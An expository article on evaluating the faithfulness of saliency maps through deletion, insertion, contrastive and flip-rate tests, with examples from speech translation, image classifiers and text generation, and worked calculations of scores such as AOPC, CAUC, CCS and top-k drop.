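# Deletion and Flip-Rate Tests of Saliency Maps for Generative Models

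## What a saliency map claims and how deletion can check it

A saliency map, also called a feature attribution, is a set of scores for how much each part of a model's input contributed to the model's output. The parts are pixels or patches of pixels in a photograph and words in a text, and the scores usually appear as a heat map over the input. People use these maps to find out why a model produced its output. A clinician might want to know whether a diagnosis rests on medically relevant evidence, or a developer might be looking for the source of an error. A map that is wrong about the model misleads both, so researchers have devised tests for the maps themselves. One of the simplest is to delete the highest-scoring parts and run the model again.

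*The Unheard Alternative* (Conti, Fucci and colleagues, 2025) studies models that translate recorded English speech into text. In one recording the speaker says "I was curious about that, too". An Italian adjective agrees in gender with the person it describes, so the translation needs either *curiosa*, for a woman, or *curioso*, for a man. The model writes *curiosa*, although the English words don't indicate the speaker's gender. *Voice, Bias, and Coreference* (Conti, Fucci and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about "I am a student", which contains no linguistic information about gender, unlike "She is a student", where the pronoun carries it. If anything in the input favoured the feminine form, it was the sound of the voice. A saliency map for *curiosa* marks certain regions of the recording as the reason the model chose that word. A deletion test has to establish whether they really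 were the reason, because nobody can tell by looking at the map.

### How masking produces a map

This model works from a spectrogram, a picture of sound with time on one axis and frequency on the other. The shade of each point shows how much energy the sound has at that frequency and moment, so a hissing *s* appears high on the frequency axis and the murmur of an *n* appears low.

To find out which parts of this picture matter, a researcher can cover some of them and see what happens to the output. This is masking. Conti and colleagues build on a masking method for speech that Fucci, Gaido and colleagues (2024), in *SPES*, designed. An algorithm first groups neighbouring points of similar energy into patches, which therefore follow the shapes of the sounds instead of a fixed grid. It does this at three levels of fineness. The program then picks about half the patches at random, sets their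 values to zero and runs the model on what remains. It repeats this 20,000 times with a fresh random selection each time, and for each run *i* it records a number *rᵢ* for how far the masking disturbed the prediction. The score of a patch is the average disturbance over the runs that masked it:

S = Σ rᵢ(1 − Mᵢ) / Σ (1 − Mᵢ)

Here *Mᵢ* is 0 if run *i* masked the patch and 1 if it did not. The other patches are masked at random, so their effects tend to average out, and a patch gets a high score if masking it regularly coincides with a large disturbance.

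Most often, *r* is the probability of the output under study on the full input minus its probability on the masked input. Fucci and colleagues prefer to measure the overall change in the model's probabilities for all possible next pieces of text (the Kullback–Leibler divergence). Other methods don't need the repeated runs. Gradient methods, for example, use the model's internals to calculate how sensitive the output is to a tiny change in each input value.

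The researcher makes many of the choices in this recipe. In these spectrograms, zero is the mean energy of the utterance, so a patch masked with zeros contains average sound. Filling the patch with noise instead would change what the original is compared with, and could produce a different map. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of the mathematics behind such methods, argue that every method makes assumptions about what it means for a feature to be absent. They also note that two methods applied to the same prediction frequently disagree, sometimes sharply, about which features rank highest. A user with two conflicting maps of one prediction needs a way to tell which describes the model better.

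### Faithfulness and plausibility

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model does, and plausibility is how convincing people find it. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argued in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that researchers often confuse the two and that this is dangerous. In their example, a judge receives a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. The judge takes the explanation to be the model's reasoning, so one that is convincing but false may be the worst kind to provide.

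For *curiosa*, a map that marked the pitch of the voice would be highly plausible, because pitch is the cue most listeners would name first. The model may have used pitch, but it may also have used another property of the voice, or a quirk of its training recordings that no listener would notice. In that case, the faithful map could look like scattered noise to a phonetician.

Jacovi and Goldberg object to checking a map by asking experts whether it looks right, because people who understood the model well enough to judge an explanation of it would not need the explanation. People can judge only whether the map matches the reasoning they expected. Gold labels have the same defect. Annotators mark in advance the words or sounds that ought to matter, so the labels record how the task should be done. When a model makes a mistake, a faithful map may well disagree with the labels because the model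 used the wrong evidence.

Explanations that help people perform better are not necessarily faithful to the model either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model's answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would find the highlighted words more convincing, so they would trust the model more often when it was right and do better at their own task, even though the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model reached its answers.

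The case is fictional, but in practice, too, one property can occur without the other. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) examined training methods that use explanations to steer models away from shortcuts, which are cues that happen to accompany the right answer. More plausible explanations did not imply that the models relied less on the shortcut.

Human judgement can still help to spot suspicious maps. If a map for *curiosa* marked only the silence before the speaker began, a reader would have good reason to question it. But the reader could not tell from the map whether the method had failed or the model was responding to something in the silence. Jacovi and Goldberg add that faithfulness comes in degrees. An explanation simplifies the process it describes, so it will always be wrong for some inputs, and the useful question is how faithful a method is for a given model, task or kind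 of input.

### Why this word rather than that one

Before anyone can test the map for *curiosa*, they must decide what it is meant to explain. "Why did the model write *curiosa*?" could mean why the translation includes a word for "curious" or why that word has a feminine ending. The reasons probably lie in different parts of the audio.

The philosopher Peter Lipton examined this kind of ambiguity in *Contrastive Explanation* (1990), which machine learning researchers usually cite for the distinction between "why P?" and "why P rather than Q?". In the terms they have adopted, P is the target, the word or class the model produced, and Q is the foil, the specific alternative. An answer to the second question is a contrastive explanation.

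Changing the foil can change the answer. Lipton's later paper *Making a Difference* gives the example of a famine in India. A drought may explain why the famine came this year rather than in other years. But if other countries had a drought too, it doesn't explain why India had a famine and they did not. The explanation may be that the Indian government failed to build up food reserves. Lipton proposes that a contrastive explanation has to cite a cause that made the difference between the target and the foil. This excludes any cause that was present on both sides, however important it was to the event. The sound of the word "curious" is such a cause. Without it the model would presumably have written neither *curiosa* nor *curioso*, so it belongs on a map for the question "why *curiosa*?" but not on one for "why *curiosa* rather than *curioso*?".

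*Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (Yin and Neubig, 2022) gives the clearest example for text. The language model GPT-2 receives "Can you stop the dog from" and continues with "barking". Ordinary saliency methods usually give the highest score to the last word, "from", which is reasonable because "from" calls for a verb ending in *-ing*. But "crying" and "walking" would fit there equally well. A contrastive map of why the model chose "barking" over "crying" picks out "dog", because barking is more typical of dogs than crying. A map of why it chose "barking" over "walking" picks out "stop", because people more often want to stop a dog from doing something annoying. The same input and output thus yield three different maps, all of which could be faithful.

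One of Yin and Neubig's formulas takes how much the target's score falls when a word is missing and subtracts how much the foil's score falls. In an invented example, masking "from" cuts the probability of the target "barking" from 0.30 to 0.05 and that of the foil "crying" from 0.28 to 0.03. "From" then scores 0.25 for the plain question, which is a large effect, but 0.25 − 0.25 = 0 for the contrast.

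Naming the foil also helps prevent misreading. Jacovi, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability*, observe that people tend to supply their own foil when they read an explanation, which may not be the one the explanation fits. For example, a reader who has gender in mind and sees a plain map for *curiosa* will assume the marked regions are the ones that indicate gender.

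### How a model writes a text

A classifier assigns one label from a fixed list, whereas a translation model produces text one token at a time, with each token depending on the ones before it. This process is called autoregressive generation. A token can be a whole word, but longer or rarer words often consist of several tokens. *How to Compute the Probability of a Word* (Pimentel and Meister, 2024) gives the example of "probability", which a model might split into *_prob* and *ability*, where the underscore marks the start of a word.

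The speech translation model has two components. An encoder turns the spectrogram into an internal representation. A decoder then uses that representation, together with the tokens written so far, to compute a probability for every token in a vocabulary of thousands. The program adds a token to the text and the decoder computes a new set of probabilities, until a special token marks the end. (Many systems keep several partial texts going at once and output the one that does best overall, so the final text need not contain the most probable token at every step.) If *x* is the audio and *y₁* to *yₙ* are the tokens, the end marker included, the probability of the whole text is the product of the steps:

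p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

So the decoder may choose a word because of the Italian it has already generated instead of the audio. One speaker in Conti and colleagues' data says "I was the classic Asian student", and the translation has *la classica studentessa asiatica*. When the decoder reaches the noun, it has already produced *la* and *classica*, both feminine, so Italian grammar almost requires *studentessa* over the masculine *studente*. For this reason SPES produces two maps for each token, one over the spectrogram and one over the earlier tokens. If masking changes an early word, every later word is also generated from different preceding text.

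Tokens also complicate the comparison of a target with a foil, because those are words. Multiplying the probabilities of a word's tokens can misstate the probability of the word. In the same sentence, the model builds *studentessa* from *_studente* and *ssa*. Multiplication gives *studentessa* a probability of 0.899 and *studente* one of 0.908, which makes the masculine form look more likely. But the model has to write *_studente* before it can complete *studentessa*, so the 0.908 includes nearly all the cases in which the word turns out feminine. Pimentel and Meister's correction multiplies the product by the probability that a new word begins after the last token, then divides by the probability that a new word begins where the first token stands. This lowers the probability of the masculine form to 0.004.

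### Deletion as a test

Researchers cannot inspect a model's reasoning directly, so every test of faithfulness uses a proxy. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) analyses tests that use the model's behaviour as the proxy. In these tests, the researcher attributes a claim about the model to the explanation and checks whether the model behaves accordingly. Different tests attribute different claims, and two tests can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. Interpreting a deletion test therefore requires knowing exactly what claim it attributes to the saliency map.

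In Jacovi and Goldberg's account, a heat map is a claim that some parts of the input matter more to the output than others. If the map for *curiosa* is right, masking the regions it marks and running the model again should change the output in the way the map implies, while masking regions with low scores should change little. When the map is meant to explain why the model wrote *curiosa*, the word only has to become less probable or disappear. An explanation of why the model wrote *curiosa* rather than *curioso* also requires that *curioso* appear instead and that the rest of the translation stay much as it was. If the model writes some unrelated word, the marked sound affected the output, but the test hasn't shown whether it affected the choice of gender. Researchers usually remove features in steps, most salient first, and plot the output against the amount removed to get a deletion curve.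 For a contrast between two words, they also record how often the model still writes one of them (coverage) and how often, when it does, it has switched to the foil (the flip rate).

This reasoning assumes that the parts of an input contribute independently of one another, an assumption that Jacovi and Goldberg identify without endorsing. It may not hold for a voice recording, because the same speaker utters every word and the cues to gender may recur throughout. Masking one word could then leave the output unchanged because the next word carries the same cue, even though the model was using both.

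## Deletion curves and prediction switches in classifiers

Researchers developed the deletion test on image classifiers, where it is simplest to run. A classifier gives a probability to every class on a fixed list, so there is one obvious number to follow as parts of the image disappear. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, set out a general version for colour photographs. Later studies vary the details, but the procedure is usually this:

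1. Rank the pixels or patches by their saliency, highest first.
2. Run the model on the intact image and record the probability of the class it predicts.
3. Remove the highest-ranked portion of what is left, for example by setting those pixels to black.
4. Run the model on the damaged image and record the probability of the same class, even if the model now prefers another.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until a chosen fraction of the image is gone.
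6. Plot the recorded probabilities against the fraction removed and calculate the area under the curve.

A faithful map should make the probability fall early, so a smaller area is better. For *K* equal steps with recorded probabilities *f₀* to *f_K*, the area is the average height of the curve, taking the midpoint of each step:

AUC = (1/K) Σ (fₖ₋₁ + fₖ)/2, for k = 1 to K

Suppose two maps of one image produce these probabilities when a program removes a quarter of the pixels at a time:

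| Fraction removed | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map A | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Map B | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The midpoints for map A are 0.7, 0.35, 0.15 and 0.1, which average 0.325. For map B they are 0.85, 0.7, 0.45 and 0.2, which average 0.55. Map A does better because its average is lower. The curves differ only between their endpoints, which match because deletion starts with the intact image and ends with a blank one whichever map sets the order.

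Samek and colleagues use the area over the curve instead, which they call the area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC:

AOPC = 1/(L + 1) × ⟨ Σ [f(x⁽⁰⁾) − f(x⁽ᵏ⁾)] ⟩, for k = 0 to L

Here *x⁽⁰⁾* is the intact image, *x⁽ᵏ⁾* is the image after *k* removals, *L* is the number of removals, and the angle brackets denote the average over all test images. A larger AOPC is better. Map A scores (0 + 0.4 + 0.7 + 0.8 + 0.8)/5 = 0.54 and map B scores 0.36. For a single image, the AOPC is the starting probability minus the average of the recorded probabilities, so it gives much the same information as the area under the deletion curve.

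The choice of where to stop matters more than the choice between the two areas. A hypothetical map C with the probabilities 0.9, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.1 is ahead of map A after the first quarter, because it has lowered the probability to 0.4 instead of 0.5. Over the whole image, its area is 0.425, which is worse than map A's. Samek and colleagues stopped after removing 100 squares of nine by nine pixels, or 15.7% of the image, because they cared only about the order of the important regions. According to *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers* (2023), most studies continue to the last pixel, but some stop at 3.6%, 30% or 50%.

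Samek and colleagues also removed pixels in random order, a baseline that every deletion test needs. Random removal damages an image too, so a falling curve is weak evidence for a map unless it falls faster than the random one. They ran the test on 5,040 images from each of three collections, replacing each square with random colours and repeating the process ten times. The best maps came from layer-wise relevance propagation, which traces the classifier's score back through the network to the pixels. Gradient maps did worse than random order on one collection. Samek and colleagues suggest that those photographs differed too much from the classifier's training images for its local sensitivities to be very informative.

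### Insertion, the reverse test

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, paired the deletion score with an insertion score. The insertion test starts from a heavily blurred copy of the image and restores the original pixels, most salient first. With a good map, the class probability should rise early, so a larger area under the insertion curve is better.

Petsiuk and colleagues used a blurred image as the starting point for insertion because adding pixels to a plain background could create sharp edges that affect the prediction. If the restored region was oval, for example, the classifier might label the image a balloon. For deletion, they replaced pixels with a constant colour because a good classifier can often fill in a small blurred patch from its surroundings.

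Petsiuk and colleagues compared their own maps, also called RISE, with those of three other methods on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. With the network ResNet50, RISE had a deletion area of 0.108 and an insertion area of 0.727. Grad-CAM, which uses the network's gradients, had 0.123 and 0.677. RISE also had the best results on both tests with an older network, VGG16. Its insertion area was better for ResNet50 than for VGG16, but its deletion area was lower, and so nominally better, for VGG16, at 0.098. Only the insertion result fits the researchers' remark that the values are better for ResNet50 because it is the better classifier. The deletion area may be lower for VGG16 because a less confident classifier starts from a lower probability and leaves less area under the curve, however good the map is. Areas are therefore safest to compare between maps of the same model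 and the same images.

Deletion and insertion do not always favour the same map. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) points out that spread-out maps do well on insertion because they bring in useful secondary detail. It prefers deletion because the early steps stay close to the original image, whereas insertion starts from an arbitrary picture far from it. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual-based Saliency Map*, ran both tests on 1,000 images and 15 sets of maps. Guided backpropagation, another gradient method, had the best deletion score for ResNet-50 but one of the worst insertion scores. Wang and colleagues' own method had the best overall score, which they calculated by subtracting the deletion area from the insertion area.

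Similar tests for text often take a single measurement instead of a curve. Shanklin and colleagues describe two. Comprehensiveness is the fall in the predicted class's probability after deleting the words the explanation selects, and sufficiency is the fall after keeping only those words. A faithful explanation should have a high comprehensiveness score and a low sufficiency score, but the two tests can conflict. Repeated evidence is one possible cause. If a film review contains both "superb" and "excellent", an explanation that selects only "superb" may pass the sufficiency test, because that word is enough for a positive verdict. It may fail the comprehensiveness test, because "excellent" remains after the deletion.

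### Where the lost probability goes

A deletion curve tracks the probability of one class. The probabilities of all the classes add up to one, so any probability that class loses goes to other classes, but the curve doesn't show which ones.

This matters most when the question is contrastive. *Two-Stage Holistic and Contrastive Explanation of Image Classification* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2023) includes an example with a photograph of two musical instruments. ResNet50 gives "cello" a probability of 0.839, "acoustic guitar" 0.081, "banjo" 0.036 and "violin" 0.021. Cello and violin are rival labels for the instrument on the right, while guitar and banjo refer to the one on the left. The paper's contrastive map for "cello" rather than "violin" marks the bottom of the body, which is large on a cello.

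Suppose two maps each bring "cello" down to 0.20 after the same number of deletions. The first removes the bottom of the body, and "violin" rises to 0.65. The second removes the entire instrument, so "violin" falls to 0.005 and "guitar" becomes the top prediction, because the guitar is the only instrument left. (The probabilities after deletion are invented.) The deletion scores would be identical. Both maps mark something the model needed for "cello", but only the first marks what separated it from "violin".

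In a two-class model, any probability the target class loses goes to the foil. With a thousand classes, as in ImageNet, that probability can go to any of the other classes, so a steep deletion curve is weak evidence about any particular foil.

### Scores that include the foil

One remedy is to measure the foil along with the target. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) did this in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, where they tried to turn one handwritten digit into another by erasing parts of it. They were testing DeepLIFT, their method for scoring pixels by comparing the network's response to an image with its response to a reference, in this case a blank image.

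To turn an 8 (the target) into a 3 (the foil), the program subtracts each pixel's saliency for "3" from its saliency for "8". It erases the pixels with the largest positive differences, up to 157 of them, or 20% of the image. It then measures the change in log-odds, defined here as the logarithm of the foil's probability divided by the target's. (Shrikumar and colleagues call the 3 the "target class", but here it is the foil.) General damage that lowers both probabilities by the same proportion leaves the log-odds unchanged.

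On 1,000 test images per digit, one version of DeepLIFT changed the log-odds more than the other backpropagation-based methods did. Guided backpropagation was poor at telling the classes apart, which Shrikumar and colleagues suggest may be because it discards negative gradients. The same method had the best deletion score for ResNet-50 in Wang and colleagues' comparison. The two studies used different networks and images, so this is not a controlled comparison, but the results are consistent with the concern that a map can highlight the features a class needs without highlighting those that distinguish it from other classes.

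Digits suit this test unusually well. *c-Eval* (2019) lists the four conversions as 8 to 3, 8 to 6, 9 to 1 and 4 to 1, and in each the old digit more or less contains the new one. Erasing can't turn a 1 into an 8, and it also can't test evidence that consists of missing strokes. Samek and colleagues note that the absence of strokes on the left is strong evidence that a digit is a 3 and not an 8. A faithful map could mark that empty space, but blanking pixels that are already blank doesn't change the image.

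Xie and colleagues carried the idea over to photographs. Their contrastive score after each deletion is

s = P(target) × (1 − P(foil))

The score *s* should drop quickly as the target's probability falls and the foil's rises. The foil can also be a group of classes, with their probabilities added together. The contrastive AUC, or CAUC, adds up *s* over the deletions and divides by the number of pixels in the image, so smaller is better. It counts only pixels whose saliency is at least half the map's maximum, because contrastive maps often have large areas of zeros that can't be ranked meaningfully. The number of pixels that meet this threshold differs between maps, so a comparison uses the smallest such number for every map.

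This leaves some of the salient pixels in the larger maps untested. The second score, CDROP, deletes them all:

CDROP = (s before − s after) / log₂(1 + max(n, τ)/τ)

Here *n* is the number of salient pixels and *τ* is 5% of the image. A map that marks up to 5% of the pixels has a divisor of 1. If it marks 15%, the divisor is 2, and the map needs twice the drop to get the same score. Xie and colleagues justify this penalty on the grounds that too many salient pixels may distract people. CDROP therefore combines faithfulness with a preference for maps that are easy to read.

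They tested four ways of making the maps on 10,000 ImageNet images. Their own method groups the top classes that the model tends to confuse, such as cello and violin, and then subtracts the maps of rivals within each group. With Grad-CAM maps of ResNet50, this reduced average CAUC from 0.0075 for ordinary maps to 0.0058 and raised average CDROP from 0.068 to 0.082. In the cello example, the ordinary map eventually produced the bigger drop in *s* but marked about five times as many pixels.

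Wang and colleagues took a different approach with their Class Deviation Score, or CDS. It divides the fall in the target's score by a penalty for changes in all the other classes:

CDS = [Z_target(x₀) − Z_target(x_c)] / (1 + E[D_KL])

*Z* is the network's raw score before it is converted to a probability, *x₀* is the original image, *x_c* is the altered image, and *D_KL* (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how much the scores of the non-target classes have changed. A high CDS means that the target's score fell and the other scores changed little. This is a sensible check for unintended changes, but it does not suit a contrastive question, because the foil is one of the classes whose scores are supposed to stay the same. If "violin" replaced "cello" exactly as the map implied, the rise in the score for "violin" would lower the CDS.

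Wang and colleagues applied the CDS to images that an optimisation program had altered slightly all over. They did not use it for ranked deletion either. For ResNet-50 on one collection, their method scored 5.56 and random noise scored 1.10. They attribute this result to the program's design, which was meant to lower the target class while holding the other classes steady, because doing so also raises the CDS.

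### The Contrastive Contrastivity Score

Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, criticise all three of these scores. They argue that the CDS considers only the target and no specific alternative. CAUC depends on a threshold that works badly for maps with few zeros, which are common with some newer kinds of network, and CDROP inherits the problem. They also object to multiplying the probabilities in *s*, saying that a foil with a low initial probability can give an informative map a misleadingly low CAUC. This complaint is strange as worded, because a low CAUC is a good result.

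Their replacement, the Contrastive Contrastivity Score or CCS, uses subtraction. For a map that explains why class B beat class A, it is

CCS = AUCα [f_A(xα) − f_B(xα)]

where *xα* is the image with its most salient fraction *α* set to black, *f* is a class's probability, and *α* goes from 10% to 90% in steps of ten points. If a map explains why a model chose "sports car" (B) over "convertible" (A), deleting the marked regions should lower "sports car" and raise "convertible", so a high CCS is good.

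The cello example shows how differently these formulas treat a real swap and general damage:

| | Intact image | Violin takes over | Guitar takes over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "cello" (target) | 0.839 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| Probability of "violin" (foil) | 0.021 | 0.650 | 0.005 |
| Log-odds, as in the digit test | −3.69 | 1.18 | −3.69 |
| Product *s* of Xie and colleagues | 0.821 | 0.070 | 0.199 |
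| Foil minus target, as in CCS | −0.818 | 0.450 | −0.195 |

The log-odds don't change when the guitar replaces the cello. The product falls by 0.62 when a map only destroys the cello, against 0.75 for the real swap, so the destructive map gets more than four fifths of the credit. This is a better reason to distrust the product than the one Elisha and colleagues give. Subtraction is better but still gives the destructive map about half the credit, because the gap narrows whenever the target falls.

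The log-odds can also mislead, because they can be high even when the model gives both classes almost no probability. If deletion left "cello" at 0.001 and "violin" at 0.01, the log-odds would be 2.30, well above the 1.18 of the real swap. None of the three measures can replace a check on whether the target and the foil are still serious candidates.

In their experiments with the CCS, Elisha and colleagues set A to the model's top class and B to the next highest class of the same general kind. Taken literally, the formula then means removing the evidence for B and measuring the lead of A, which was already ahead, so the score could be positive without any change in the prediction. The CCS also doesn't subtract the probabilities on the intact image, so its size partly reflects the initial gap between A and B. The three other scores they propose, for questions about whole groups of classes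 such as why "car" and not "truck", do subtract them.

Comparing several methods on the same images and model is less affected, since the starting gap is the same for all of them. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the results were:

| Method | CCS (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | CDROP × 100 (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterated Integrated Attributions | 25.07 | 11.41 | 7.85 |
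| Grad-CAM | 22.64 | 14.73 | 8.15 |
| Score-CAM | 22.10 | 14.59 | 8.40 |
| SHAP | 15.91 | 20.29 | 5.63 |
| Integrated Gradients | 13.48 | 18.45 | 7.54 |

Iterated Integrated Attributions, which combines gradients from several layers of the network, had the highest CCS for all four networks and all three image collections, but came only third on CDROP. Elisha and colleagues call this surprising, given how focused its maps look, and count it as evidence against CDROP. But how focused a map looks concerns its plausibility, and several of these researchers had also designed the method. The disagreement shows that at least one of the two scores measures something other than contrastive faithfulness, but not which one.

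The CCS and the ordinary deletion score, however, rank the five methods in nearly the same order, with only two pairs of neighbours swapped. On this evidence, the contrastive score adds little to a ranking of methods, though it could still matter for a particular image and foil.

### Counting changed decisions

A researcher can record when the model's prediction changes instead of how far a probability falls. For a text classifier, the program deletes words in order of saliency, starting with the highest, until the predicted class changes. The score is the fraction of words deleted, and lower is better. If the prediction for a twenty-word review changes after three deletions with one map and after nine with another, the maps score 0.15 and 0.45.

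This measure is easy to interpret because users generally act on a model's decision, not its probabilities. But it ignores any change in probability that does not switch the predicted class, such as a fall from 0.99 to 0.51 in a two-class task. A fall from 0.51 to 0.49 counts as a complete success, so almost any map scores well on texts near the boundary. Some texts may never change class, even when few words are left. The researcher then has to exclude them or give them the worst possible score, and either choice alters the average.

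With more than two classes, it again matters where the probability went. A target class with a probability of 0.20 can still be the prediction if every other class has a lower one, and when the prediction changes, it may change to a class that is not of interest. In the photograph with two instruments, a switch from "cello" to "acoustic guitar" would count as much as a switch to "violin".

### Flip rates for edited texts

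The term "flip rate" is also common in research on counterfactual explanations, where it has a different meaning. A counterfactual explanation is a rewritten input that gets a different output. *Let the CAT out of the bag* (Chemmengath, Azad and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of the headline "Movie Studios to sue illegal film file traders", which a classifier assigned to science and technology. When the paper's program, CAT, replaced "file" with "tax", the classifier changed its label to business. The paper defines the flip rate as the fraction of inputs for which an edit changes the prediction.

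CAT uses a saliency map from Integrated Gradients to find the important words, and a language model to generate replacements or insertions at those places. It then runs the candidates through the classifier and keeps the ones that do best on several criteria, including a change of class, fluency and closeness to the original. If one edit is not enough, it makes another.

On 500 news headlines, CAT changed every prediction, while an earlier method called GYC changed 42% of them. The comparison is slightly uneven because CAT may move a text to any other class, whereas GYC has to reach a class the user names in advance, which is harder. A perfect flip rate is also weak evidence that the edits are good. With a different classifier, CAT and another method, MICE, both changed the prediction for every headline, but MICE's edits amounted to 42% of the headline's length and CAT's to 19%. Chemmengath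 and colleagues therefore report the size of the edits next to the flip rate.

*CELL your Model* (Luss, Miehling and Dhurandhar, 2024) extended the approach to chatbots. CELL masks parts of the prompt, fills the gaps with a language model and sends the new prompt to the chatbot. A chatbot writes free text and has no class to flip, so the user supplies a scoring function that compares the new response with the original. One such function estimates whether the new response contradicts the original, and another whether it is less helpful. A new prompt counts as a success when the score passes a threshold.

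The flip rate depends heavily on what the user counts as a flip. Luss and colleagues tested CELL on 500 prompts with Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, editing two words at a time. The edits produced a less helpful response for 95% of the prompts but a contradictory one for 71%.

Neither figure scores a saliency map, because CAT and CELL can add words, and an added word is new evidence. The headline's predicted label may have changed to business because "file" was removed or because "tax" was added, and the flip alone doesn't show which. Both programs also query the model as they search, so a high flip rate shows that the search works. A test of a saliency map has to fix the ranking before any deletion and add as little new evidence as possible.

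## Measuring the effect of deletion when the output is text

A classifier given a damaged input still outputs a class from its list, but a translation model can output any text. Suppose a researcher masks the sounds that a map marks as important for *curiosa*, and the model writes *interessata* ("interested") instead, which is also feminine. The model could also write *mi incuriosiva* ("it intrigued me"), which doesn't indicate the speaker's gender, or an unrelated sentence. A program that only checks whether *curiosa* is still there would record the same result in all three cases.

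Comparing whole texts word by word picks up differences that don't matter. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models*, give the example of "Targeted radiation therapy is suggested" and "We suggest targeted radiation therapy", which give the same medical advice. They also point out that chatbots choose their words partly at random, so two answers to the same prompt can differ even without any deletion.

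One early change can also cause others later in the text. If *la classica studentessa* became *il classico studente*, a researcher would count three changed words, although all three may result from a single switch from feminine to masculine.

Researchers measure the effect of deletion on output text in two main ways. Re-scoring keeps the original output and calculates how much less probable the deletion makes it. Regeneration has the model generate a new output, which the researcher compares with the original.

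### Re-scoring the original text

To re-score a text, a program gives the model the damaged input, feeds it the original output one token at a time, and records the probability of the next original token at each step. The model always receives the original preceding tokens, even where it would now have written something else. This is called teacher forcing. Researchers usually add the logarithms of the probabilities because their product is extremely small for a long text.

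Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, define a simple measure of this kind, the top-k drop:

Top-k drop = log p(Y | X) − log p(Y | X without its k highest-scoring parts)

*X* is the input and *Y* is the original response. A good map should produce a large drop. The measure comes from *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024), which used it to test methods for finding the passages of a source text that a response relied on.

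A hypothetical answer has four tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.9. A deletion lowers only the second, to 0.1. The probability of the answer falls from 0.583 to 0.073, so its log-probability drops by log 8, or about 2.08. The drop would be the same if the deletion had made every token about 40% less probable. The total drop doesn't distinguish an effect on one token from an effect on all of them, so a researcher has to look at the individual tokens as well.

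The top-k drop tests only the highest-scoring parts of the map. The linear datamodeling score tests the rest too, using many random deletions. For each deletion, the summed saliency of the deleted parts gives a predicted effect, and re-scoring the text gives the actual effect. The score is the rank correlation between the predicted and actual effects. In *ContextCite*, this correlation was lower when the parts were single words than when they were sentences. One reason may be that words depend on one another more strongly than sentences do, so their effects don't simply add up.

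*XPrompt* (Chang, Cao and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the dependence between words with the prompt "Write a story about the doctor and his patient". Deleting either "doctor" or "patient" has little effect because the model can infer one from the other. A method that deletes one word at a time therefore gives the highest score to "his". XPrompt instead searches for the group of words whose joint removal makes the original story least probable.

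As with CAT and CELL, a good result on the quantity that the search optimises mainly shows that the search worked. Chang and colleagues also compare the texts by word frequency and meaning, which are more independent checks because the search doesn't optimise them directly.

### The Attribution Contract

A researcher who re-scores a text still has to decide which probability to measure and what to hold fixed. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, argues that a saliency score for generated text has no definite meaning until someone has made these choices. A contract states five of them:

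- **Score:** the quantity to explain, such as the log-probability of a token.
- **Conditioning:** whatever stays fixed during the analysis.
- **Output:** the token or passage to explain.
- **Process:** how the model generates text, for example from left to right, or by refining a whole draft in several rounds, as diffusion models do.
- **Eligible features:** the parts of the input that can receive saliency.

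Nguyen's example is a model that translates "The dog is black" as *Le chien est noir*. The same model and the same attribution method can answer at least three questions about it:

| Question | Output | Held fixed | Eligible features |
|---|---|---|---|
| What helped the model predict *noir*? | *noir* | Nothing | The prompt and *Le chien est* |
| Which words of the prompt explain *noir*, given the French so far? | *noir* | *Le chien est* | The prompt |
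| Which words of the prompt explain the translation? | *Le chien est noir* | The whole translation | The prompt |

For the question in the top row, most of the saliency falls on *Le chien est* because those words help predict what comes next. For the question below it, the saliency concentrates on "black". Both maps can be faithful. Concluding from the top question's map that the prompt hardly mattered is a mistake, which Nguyen calls the self-attribution fallacy.

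Nguyen measured the potential for this mistake using 120 factual questions, the language model OLMoE-1B-7B and the gradient method Integrated Gradients. When the map included every preceding token, the model's own earlier words received 29% of the saliency and the question received 25%. Restricting the map to the prompt changed about half of its five highest-ranked tokens.

The choice of score made a similar difference. Nguyen compared maps for a token's probability, its log-probability and its logit (the raw value before conversion to a probability). Rank correlations between the maps were only 0.47 to 0.62, although all three scores were for the same token.

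Under the contract, a deletion test should perturb only the eligible features, keep the conditioning fixed and measure the change in the contract's score. For a map of a whole translation, this means altering the prompt and re-scoring the original French. If the model wrote a new translation instead, it would not be the output that the map explains, and the test would show what the model writes without certain words rather than why the original translation was probable.

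This rule follows from Nguyen's definitions, not from an experiment. It doesn't make regeneration a worse test in general. Whether a model would have given different advice is a question about new text, and re-scoring the old text can't answer it. The rule excludes only the use of one kind of test to judge a map that answers the other kind of question.

Nguyen also ran deletion and insertion tests for the question in the top row of the table, using up to 12 token positions and comparing the map's order with five random orders. The map's order did better than random order on 91% of target tokens for deletion and 78% for insertion.

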